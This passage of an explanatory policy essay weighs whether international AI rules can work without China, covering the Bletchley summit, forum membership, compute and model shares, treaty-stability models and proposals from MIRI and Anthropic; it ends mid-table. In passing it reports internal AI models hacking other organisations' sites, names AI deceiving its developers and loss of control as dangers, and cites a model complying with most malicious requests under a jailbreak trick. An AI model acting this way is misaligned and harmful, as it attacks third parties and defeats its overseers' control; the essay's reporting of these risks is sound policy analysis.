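# Excluding China from AI Rule-Making: Can Technology Norms Work Without the Largest Producers?

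## Who makes AI rules, and where China sits

Governments write international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in several overlapping forums, some open to every country and others only to selected countries. China belongs to some of these forums but not others, although companies in China and the United States develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Since at least 2023, governments have disagreed about whether China should help write the rules or whether a smaller group of countries should agree on the text first.

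That year Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments and technology companies at Bletchley Park in southern England. The summit focused on frontier models, AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The invitation caused a row in London. In a letter, Liz Truss asked her successor as prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to think again, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Tensions over Chinese spying were already high. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post recalled accusations of espionage in parliament and a warning from MI5, the domestic security service, that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people. Sunak kept the invitation, arguing that a serious strategy had to try to engage every leading AI power. China accepted, but the United States tightened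 its controls on AI chips two weeks before the summit, and Chatham House thought a last-minute withdrawal was still possible.

China came. On the first day Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported. The same day 28 countries, the United States and China among them, agreed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union (EU), by the count in The National (2023). (Tallies of 29 include the EU.)

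On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller ministerial meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" participants, and Britain left China off the list. China's science ministry then announced that Wu had attended, though The Japan Times (2023) noted that he did not appear in the official handshakes or the family photograph. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, partly explained the arrangement by saying that like-minded countries were working together in some sessions and that China might not belong in those. The meeting produced an agreement on testing AI models. China did not back it, and its science ministry declined to say why.

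A norm is a shared expectation about what states or companies should do, whether or not it is legally binding. A rule is a norm written precisely enough that one can tell whether it was kept. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, is a loose norm that affirmed that AI poses risks and promised cooperation in finding and reducing them. The agreement to test models before release, which China did not join, is closer to a rule.

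### The venues

Forums for AI rules differ most in how they admit members. Like-minded coalitions, such as the G7 group of advanced economies, admit states by shared values or alliance, while universal bodies, such as the United Nations (UN), are open to every state. Before the Bletchley summit, GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reported that some people consulted about the summit thought it might be a fleeting chance to bring China into AI governance, since China was likely to remain outside the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. China has remained outside both.

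The table shows China's place in the main venues and gives the founding or signing date where an entry rests on one. The entries for the G7, the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026, draw on *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

| Venue | What it does | China's place |
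| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Non-binding AI principles, first adopted in 2019 | Absent: not a member |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Code of conduct for AI developers (2023) and a reporting framework, updated in May 2026 | Absent: not a member |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Absent: not among the first signatories, September 2024 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint work by government bodies that test models | Absent: not among the founding members, November 2024 |
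| AI summit series | Declarations by the governments attending | Signatory at Bletchley (2023) and Paris (2025) |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Discussion among all 193 member states, with scientific reports to inform it | Member; two of the panel's 40 experts are from China and serve in a personal capacity |
| WAICO | Cooperation on AI development and governance | Founder and prospective host |

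China is absent from the venues that have done the most detailed work, which includes a code for developers, a binding treaty and testing methods. It is present in venues where the texts are general or don't yet exist. This pattern is rough and does little to explain why China is absent. China could not have applied for a seat at the G7, but it attended the Bletchley summit and did not back the testing agreement there.

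China also takes part in wider AI diplomacy. It hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in 2026, including a July meeting of digital and AI ministers. That same month, at a Geneva summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating models. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, for securing the supply of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of its June 2026 summit, not including China. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would harden the division of AI governance into two camps.

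Membership in a forum can also matter less than it appears to. The G7 leaders met in France in June 2026, a month after the update to the Hiroshima reporting framework, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

### How much of AI China makes

Excluding a country from rule-making matters in proportion to what it produces. A major producer is a country that makes a large share of what a rule covers, such as chips, models, missiles or reactors. In AI, the most cited measure is compute, the processing power used to train and run models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) put 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

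Those shares are less certain than they appear. They match an estimate that Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, dates to May 2025, more than a year before the UN panel reported. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the split between countries in its dataset as broadly representative, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's data as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is hard to see from outside.

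A second method gives a similar picture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records may miss smuggled chips, so this estimate of China's share could be too low as well. Still, the American lead is roughly five to one when counting known clusters and seven to one by this quite different method.

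The gap is narrower in models. According to the United Nations panel, institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. This count treats minor and flagship releases alike, so it doesn't measure quality. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The commercial gap is far wider. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

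China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, are published so that anyone can run and alter them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face, the principal website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Of the new adaptations that appeared in February 2026, 70% were based on Chinese models.

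Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts once. Lambert and Brand checked the trend against OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and found that Chinese models handled 72.7% of the text processed by its most used open models in January 2026. Lambert and Brand, Hugging Face (2026) and Rai (2026) all put China first, but their totals depend heavily on what they count. Hugging Face, counting every kind of model on its site, gave China 41% of the past year's downloads, the largest share of any country. Rai reported in August that Alibaba's open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. At the rate Lambert and Brand measured for Qwen in February, about 154 million a month, Qwen would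 gain less than 1 billion in six months, so the newer figure must reflect either very fast growth or a wider count.

China is the largest AI producer only on some measures. It is the largest source of open-weight models by downloads, and Stanford HAI ranks it first in AI publications, citations and patent output. The United States leads in compute, notable models and revenue, and it too has refused to endorse some joint texts. The question of what a rule loses when a major producer stays away therefore applies to both countries.

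### What a rule can aim at

AI rules can govern the supply of inputs, the building of models or their use, and different producers matter in each case.

Inputs are the chips and the machines that make them. According to the United Nations panel, single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML of the Netherlands in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits; TSMC of Taiwan in leading-edge chip production; and Nvidia of the United States in chip design. China is mainly a buyer. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Governments act on inputs through export controls, national laws that require permission before listed goods, software or knowledge leave the country. When several supplier countries agree on what not to sell and to whom,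 they form a supplier regime. The American chip restrictions of October 2023 are export controls aimed at China, and they do not require its consent, but they depend on the Netherlands, Taiwan and any other place where China could buy the same thing.

Rules on building tell developers what to do while they train a model and before they release it, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or reporting the results. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and nearly all the companies at the frontier are in the United States or China. Those two governments therefore have legal authority over most of the development, and a rule on building that omits either country leaves out a large part of it. In June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary framework under which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release.

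Use is far more spread out. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and each government can regulate what happens on its own territory, wherever the model came from. The EU's transparency rules for AI, in force since August 2026, work this way, and so would the G7's proposals to adapt chatbots to a child's age. For rules on use, the size of a market matters more than the number of models its companies build. A large market's rules can also spread abroad, as in the Brussels effect, where firms that sell in Europe follow EU rules everywhere because they find it easier.

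Open-weight models upset this division of labour. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. The United Nations panel judged that once a model's weights are public, the developer has almost no means of preventing misuse, and others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. Regulators can still pursue the person who misuses it. But to stop a dangerous model from circulating, they have to reach the developer before publication, and the developer of an open-weight model is now more likely than not to be Chinese.

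### When a rule is effective

A rule can fail by asking for little, by applying to few of the people who matter, or by going unobserved. It is useful to treat effectiveness as the product of these three things:

effectiveness = how much the rule demands × how much of the activity it covers × how well its members keep it

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. If a rule would halve a risk when everyone followed it, covers 85% of the activity, and is followed by its members 90% of the time, it scores 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.38. Because the factors are multiplied, a rule with almost none of one factor scores low even if the other two are high. For example, the two largest AI powers signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it required very little.

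Diplomats often describe rules in terms of depth and breadth instead. Depth is how much a rule demands of its members, which is the first factor in the product. Breadth is how many countries the rule covers, which differs from coverage because AI is so concentrated. In the UN panel's figures, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover 90% of the computing power, and an agreement among all other countries would cover 10%.

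The production figures show how much coverage a rule loses when one major producer stays out and every other country joins.

| Activity | Covered without China | Covered without the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 85% | 25% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 67% | 45% |
| Downloads of the main open language models, to March 2026 | 44% | 64% |

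These percentages imply a limit on how much softening is worth accepting to get China's signature. Suppose that China joins only if the others soften the text, and that members comply equally well either way. For a rule about large computing clusters, including China is worthwhile if the softening removes less than 15% of what the rule would otherwise have required. The limit is 33% for notable models and 56% for open-model downloads. A smaller coalition changes the first figure only slightly. If China joined a rule that only the United States had adopted, coverage would rise from 75% to 90%, and the limit would be 17%. For an American signature, the limits are 75% for clusters, 55% for notable models and 36% for open-model downloads.

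The other terms in the product can also change. Coverage can shrink through leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves to places the rule does not cover, and it can grow through the Brussels effect. How well members comply depends partly on verification, the parties' means of checking on one another. A government that signs the text and then ignores it adds only nominal coverage.

The arithmetic has two weaknesses. Depth has no natural unit, so any claim that a compromise removed 15% of a rule's content is a judgement. The product also works only if harm rises in proportion to the amount of activity left uncovered. That is a reasonable assumption for chatbots that mislead children, where each extra user outside the rule adds a little harm. It fails if a single model could do enormous damage, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Coverage of 95% may then be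 hardly better than 50%, because one open-weight release from a developer outside the rule could cause the damage.

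## The case for having the major producers in from the start

In September 2023, James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended inviting China to the Bletchley summit, saying Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology. HuffPost UK reported the remark together with an objection from Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, who called China a threat and said that engaging with it "only makes us look weak".

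A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that every leading AI power had to be engaged. He added that governments did not yet agree on what the risks were and could not work together on them until they did. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he told those who had opposed inviting China, and those who had expected it to refuse to sign, that they had been wrong. But he applied the principle of engaging every leading power only in part. He wanted China's help in describing the dangers, but limited the agreement on testing for them to like-minded governments.

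Neither man explained how a rule would fail without China. Others have since offered five reasons to include it: restricted activity moves abroad, rivals won't hold back alone, nobody can check what an absent country does, talks help each side learn about the other, and governments resist rules they didn't help write. A reader can accept some of these reasons and reject others, and they don't all call for the same remedy.

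### How a rule could fail

The economist Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) gives an example of leakage, in which some countries' cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals would shift production and use to countries outside the treaty. Something similar could have happened in AI in the summer of 2026. The US government used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. But it exempted Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. American customers who disliked the restrictions could therefore switch to those models.

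It is unclear how many went. Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in downloads a year earlier, so their popularity isn't evidence of leakage. Leakage can also give members of an agreement a reason to act against outsiders. Barrett thought the ozone treaty's threat of trade restrictions was believable mainly because members feared losing business to countries that stayed out. The argument for inclusion is much stronger where a single leak is enough. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives the example of published software that helps people design biological weapons.

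American officials most often make the argument about rivals. On 8 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, draws a different conclusion from the same premise. In an essay that month he called for slower development and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht applied similar reasoning to companies, saying that almost as much risk remains if one major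 developer defects from an agreement to slow down.

Taken literally, Bessent's claim is too strong. The United States restricted its own models that summer without any promise from China. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models in July, after internal models hacked other organisations' sites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. But these interruptions were short, and each addressed a danger that the government or company had its own good reasons to fear. A pause lasting years would mean giving up far more, and the worry about rivals would be harder to dismiss.

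Long-term restraint also requires some way of checking on the other side. Without permission, governments can look for large data centres from satellites and estimate how much electricity they use, but they can't read the training code that way. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, called verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but said the science behind them was still at an early stage.

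Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between two rival powers in which monitoring is costly and either side can advance in secret. The pause holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that starts cheating later needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example the pause can hold until month 18.9. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the values Gan chose, but the link between the cost of monitoring and how long the agreement lasts is more general. It favours inclusion, because a country that admits inspectors is cheaper to monitor than one that keeps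 them out.

Some former US officials want talks for a more self-interested reason that doesn't depend on goodwill. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quoted Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

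Knowing the other side could also matter in an emergency. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts whose discussions inform official talks warn that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years of unofficial US-China meetings on AI and national security to discuss why such contact should continue despite the rivalry. All this supports talking to China, but a government could do that regularly and still write its rules only with its allies.

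### Buy-in from the countries left out

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan argued in a piece for the research organisation GovAI that countries which take part early and feel valued are more likely to stay committed. She was writing about resentment in the Global South (broadly, developing countries), not about China. Early participation also keeps the first texts from setting a framing that other countries will later reject. For instance, a poorer country may see a text that dwells on the spread of dangerous technology as a plan to hold back its development.

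Adan gave two precedents, both led by major economies. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment would have protected foreign investors, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement would have tightened the enforcement of intellectual property. She thought both had faltered because they caused mistrust among the countries left out. They are rather weak evidence for this, because participants did much of the damage themselves. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

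Adan also warned that excluded countries might join a competing coalition organised by China. She pointed to China's Belt and Road investment programme and to a new AI study group within BRICS, a club of large emerging economies. China founded WAICO three years later, which fits her prediction. Earlier invitations might not have prevented this, however, since a government may want to lead its own organisation even if it has a seat in others.

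Her argument changes when applied to China. A small country that rejects a rule mostly harms its own standing, whereas China can keep building frontier models. Chinese complaints in 2026 were also as much about the content of American proposals as about the lack of a seat. A CCTV commentary discussed in the Center for American Progress report demanded that the United States first prove that its rules bound American companies equally. When Amodei published his essay, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had asked for cooperation with China but also for continued limits on the chips it can buy. An invitation would not have removed that grievance. Singer thought that Beijing's position might change as Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

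### Why large voluntary agreements tend to be weak

Inviting more countries has a drawback, which Barrett (1994) worked out for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving. Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little to improve on having no agreement.

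Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gave an example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is:

net benefit = w × Q − c × q² / 2

Here q is the pollution one country cleans up, and Q is the total for all ten countries. Each unit cleaned up anywhere is worth w to each country, and the cost of cleaning rises with c. Barrett set w at 10 and c at 0.25. A country acting alone cleans up w/c, or 40 units, because another unit would cost it more than the unit is worth to it. Treaty members count each other's benefits too, so each member of a three-country treaty cleans up three times as much.

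| Treaty members | Units cleaned up by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

A member of a four-country treaty earns 5,600 but would earn 6,200 as an outsider to a three-country treaty, so it leaves. A member of a three-country treaty earns 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. The treaty therefore settles at three members. Total net benefits rise from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation, so the ten countries capture about 12% of the possible gain.

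In this model, a treaty holds together because the remaining members do less when one leaves. In a large group, one departure does little harm to each of the others, so they have no reason to cut back much, and the punishment is mild. Treaties are also harder to sustain when the gains from cooperation are large. Such gains generally arise where countries should be doing far more than they would choose to do alone, so a member that leaves avoids a large burden. Only a harsh punishment would keep it in, but that would also hurt the countries imposing it.

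The number three is specific to this example. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett found that the largest number of countries able to sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem. But nearly all the world's countries could sustain it only when they had little to gain. He also modeled repeated dealings between countries in a version for the FAO. In one set of runs, the largest group that could sustain full cooperation shrank from 102 countries to 67 as the gains more than doubled.

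These models are simple, and later theorists have found that large groups can hold together if costs rise in a different way, or if the countries that benefit most can also act most cheaply. AI may also be harder to govern than pollution in one respect. A country that stays out of a pollution treaty still gets cleaner air without paying for it, and one that stays out of an AI treaty might gain a commercial or military lead as well as the added safety.

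Both camps can use Barrett's result. Supporters of like-minded coalitions can say that a treaty open to all 193 UN members will probably require little, and that small groups can require more. Supporters of inclusion can reply that the important question is which countries are in the small group. Suppose that only two countries share the problem in Barrett's example, with the same costs and benefits. Each earns 800 if they cooperate and 600 if they don't. If either leaves, the treaty ends and its own payoff falls to 600, so both stay and capture all of the possible gain. Barrett saw a "huge qualitative difference" between games with two players and games with three. Two countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain full cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate, whereas three or more may not be able to.

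Most of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, which makes it much closer to a two-player game than climate change is. On this reading, Barrett's result supports a small group that includes both countries over a universal conference or a coalition that omits one of them. The result applies imperfectly because Barrett assumes identical countries, whereas the United States is well ahead in computing power and so would give up more by stopping.

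### A draft agreement built on two countries

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades.

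An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The council would act by consensus, appoint the head of a technical body and approve surprise inspections. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an urgent case, the head could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to its debates or make them council members.

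The main limits apply to training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility.

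Members would also restrict research, because a limit on computing power alone would weaken steadily as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that rate has continued, a training run at their limit of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 produces what would have taken three times as much computing power when they published the draft.

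Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because a joint pause would last longer than an American one. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, whereas if China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. That is still far too short for their purpose, so they want almost every country to join eventually. They expect the two leading powers to be able to bring in the rest, and a small council can change the rules quickly. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips. Members could impose sanctions on a country that pursued superintelligence anyway and, if those failed, could disrupt its project by other means.

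Scher and colleagues admit that governments have no political will for such an agreement, that their thresholds are guesses, and that the United States would give up its lead and might expose secrets to inspectors. Some 190 other countries would also receive rules from two governments that hold vetoes and control the supply of chips. Adan warned about this kind of exclusion, and Scher and colleagues respond mainly by hoping that other governments will come to share their view of the danger.

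The Center for American Progress report proposes much smaller steps between the same two countries: an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The report argues that self-interest is enough and that the two governments need not trust each other. It suggests that China's Communist Party has reason to fear that an American company will rush out an uncontrollable model and cause chaos in China. Talks in 2026 moved a little in this direction. The presidents' summit that September produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but US officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents.

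### Presence, consent and compliance

A government can attend a meeting without joining every agreement made there, as China did with the testing agreement at Bletchley. When American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, each side largely repeated its known position, according to a commentary in Project Syndicate.

In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) still thought Britain had been right to invite China. By then Chinese leaders were praising the summit, and a major Communist Party plan had linked AI safety to national security. The invitation may have contributed to these developments, but growing concern among China's own scientists could explain them equally well. Singer's defence of inclusion covers dangers that both governments fear, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon or a powerful system that deceives its developers. He warned,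 however, that technical exchanges on safety might accidentally improve Chinese AI, and he saw little to negotiate over a Chinese law that requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

A government can also agree to a rule and then break it. Barrett was less worried about this than most. He noted that states have an excellent record of keeping the treaties they sign, though that may only mean they sign what they would have done anyway. He also argued that the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so if a treaty's members can punish departure severely enough to prevent it, they can prevent cheating too.

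That reasoning works only if the other members can see the cheating. A country gives notice when it withdraws from a treaty, but not when it trains a model in a hidden data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of building compliance checks into AI chips, treats an agreement's stability as dependent on how much the first country to defect would gain in the AI race. Secrecy increases that gain because it delays the other members' response. An AI agreement that China signed without allowing inspections could therefore leave the United States worse off than no agreement, if American companies complied and Chinese ones did not. China would face the same risk if the United States signed without allowing inspections.

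## The case for letting like-minded countries write the rules first

In October 2023 Liz Truss wrote to Sunak that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at an AI summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law" (City A.M., *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*). She also thought Beijing had different aims for AI, which it saw as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". Her precedent was Britain's 2020 decision to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks, and she thought the same caution should have guided the summit invitations. Chatham House noted her emphasis on working with allies.

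Iain Duncan Smith cared more about what the invitation would signal. According to HuffPost UK, he wanted China left out because it was not part of the "free world". *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that Duncan Smith found the invitation "astonishing" and said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". Inspectors who could catch China cheating would largely answer Truss's objection but not Duncan Smith's, which would stand even if China kept every promise. Not all Conservative critics of Beijing opposed the invitation. Bob Seely, who had pressed for a tougher line, called it "broadly good news", although he saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing "and then do their own thing".

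Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm, made a fuller case before the summit, based partly on China's record inside international bodies. It argued that China had broken market-opening promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and had tried to move internet standards into the International Telecommunication Union, where only governments can negotiate. Huawei had promoted a new internet protocol that would have let network operators read and block traffic. China had made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they voted. These episodes are a better argument for vigilance than for exclusion, because Air Street also reported that many of the attempts had failed once democracies organised against them.

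Its other main argument, which is harder to answer, is that democracies had not yet decided whether AI rules should prevent catastrophes, set fair standards of use or widen access to the technology. A government that hasn't settled its own aims is badly placed to bargain with a rival that has. Bletchley gives this some support, since the like-minded governments agreed on testing a day after signing a much vaguer text with China, though neither was legally binding.

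### A coalition designed to grow

A coalition that writes rules without China still needs a way to get Chinese companies to follow them. In 2020, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that about a dozen "techno-democracies" form a standing group to coordinate technology policy. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Fontaine had commented on in draft, called for a more ambitious coalition of democracies that would control the supply of advanced chips and use it to attract new members.

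Each member would regulate AI at home. Independent testers would examine models above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A member's government could block a model that failed. Members would make their rules compatible so that companies faced similar standards across the group. They would trade chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another but refuse them to adversaries. Democracies would start the group and admit other countries as they met its standards.

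Amodei thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, so he rejects the idea that AI is mainly a matter of trade policy. For the same reason, he wants members to defend one another as well as regulate together, and he would require them to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it.

China's Communist Party could hardly meet those conditions without dismantling much of its surveillance system. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, but says the coalition would in any case put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. His plan therefore has two aims, to write rules that outsiders will want to accept and to hold back those that refuse. These aims can conflict, because the more determined the members are to hold China back whatever it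 does, the less China gains by following their rules.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before Amodei's essay, argues for holding China back. Anthropic wants governments to close gaps in the chip controls and stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. It thinks these steps could give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If an American company then developed a dangerous new ability, China would not match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use the time to write rules. Companies with a comfortable lead would also face less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and Washington would have more leverage in talks with Beijing.

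In support of American leadership, Anthropic points to weaker safety practices in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about those models, but it doesn't show that a larger American lead would improve Chinese practice. The lead would give the United States leverage only if it were willing to trade something for China's cooperation. Anthropic wants to lock in the lead, so it is unclear what China would get in return.

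Anthropic also has money at stake. It sells access to closed models, and the measures it recommends would slow Chinese companies that offer similar models cheaply or for free. It also wants the US government to promote American AI abroad. But Amodei is asking for a law that would let the government block his own products. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, and its claim that Huawei produces few chips is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

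### Why a small group might write a stronger rule

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that international agreements become deeper if they start with few members and admit others gradually. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven countries, numbered from the one that wants the strictest limit on pollution to the one that wants the loosest. Members vote on a single limit that binds them all. If all eleven join, the majority settles on the limit that country 6 wants, because five countries want it stricter and five want it looser. If only countries 1 to 5 join, they settle on country 3's stricter limit.

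The founders then have to protect their limit as other countries join. If they admitted everyone and kept simple majority voting, the limit would loosen to country 6's preference. Downs and his colleagues assumed that decisions need a two-thirds majority, which here means eight votes out of eleven. Exactly eight countries want a looser limit than country 3's, so all of them must agree to any loosening, including country 4, which wants only a slightly looser limit. If the countries are evenly spaced, country 4 will refuse to go further than country 5's preference, which preserves much of the founders' strictness. The founders can also admit each country only once it is willing to accept something close to the existing limit. The European Community began this way, with six states that were ready to integrate their economies further than their neighbours were.

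Gilligan objected that the result depends on holding every member to the same limit. Many treaties set different limits, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, under which countries may pollute by different amounts. In Gilligan's own model, where countries bargain over separate limits, adding a reluctant country does not force the keen ones to do less, and excluding it only loses its contribution. He also pointed out that the founders of the postwar trade system invited states widely, and that India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, was an early member.

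Whether Downs or Gilligan is the better guide depends on the AI rule. Governments could agree to different ceilings on computing power or different numbers of inspections, so a reluctant China could accept a lighter obligation without weakening anyone else's. But a ban on publishing models that help people make biological weapons has to be the same everywhere, because a lighter version for one country would still allow dangerous models to be released. A reluctant participant can weaken the text of such a rule, but this kind of rule also most needs every major producer to comply.

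### Making it costly to stay out

In Barrett's models, members punish a country that leaves by doing less of what the treaty requires, which hurts them too. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a trade penalty instead. Members of his club each keep a minimum carbon price at home and charge a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and looked for a stable club under each of 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. A club is stable if no group of regions would gain by changing its membership.

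With no tariff, no region joined. Nordhaus also started some runs with a coalition of the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which had no tariff penalty, and the coalition collapsed every time. One of his examples shows why. The carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are the United States' net gains in billions of dollars a year.

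| | United States joins | United States stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tariff | –1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | –8.6 |

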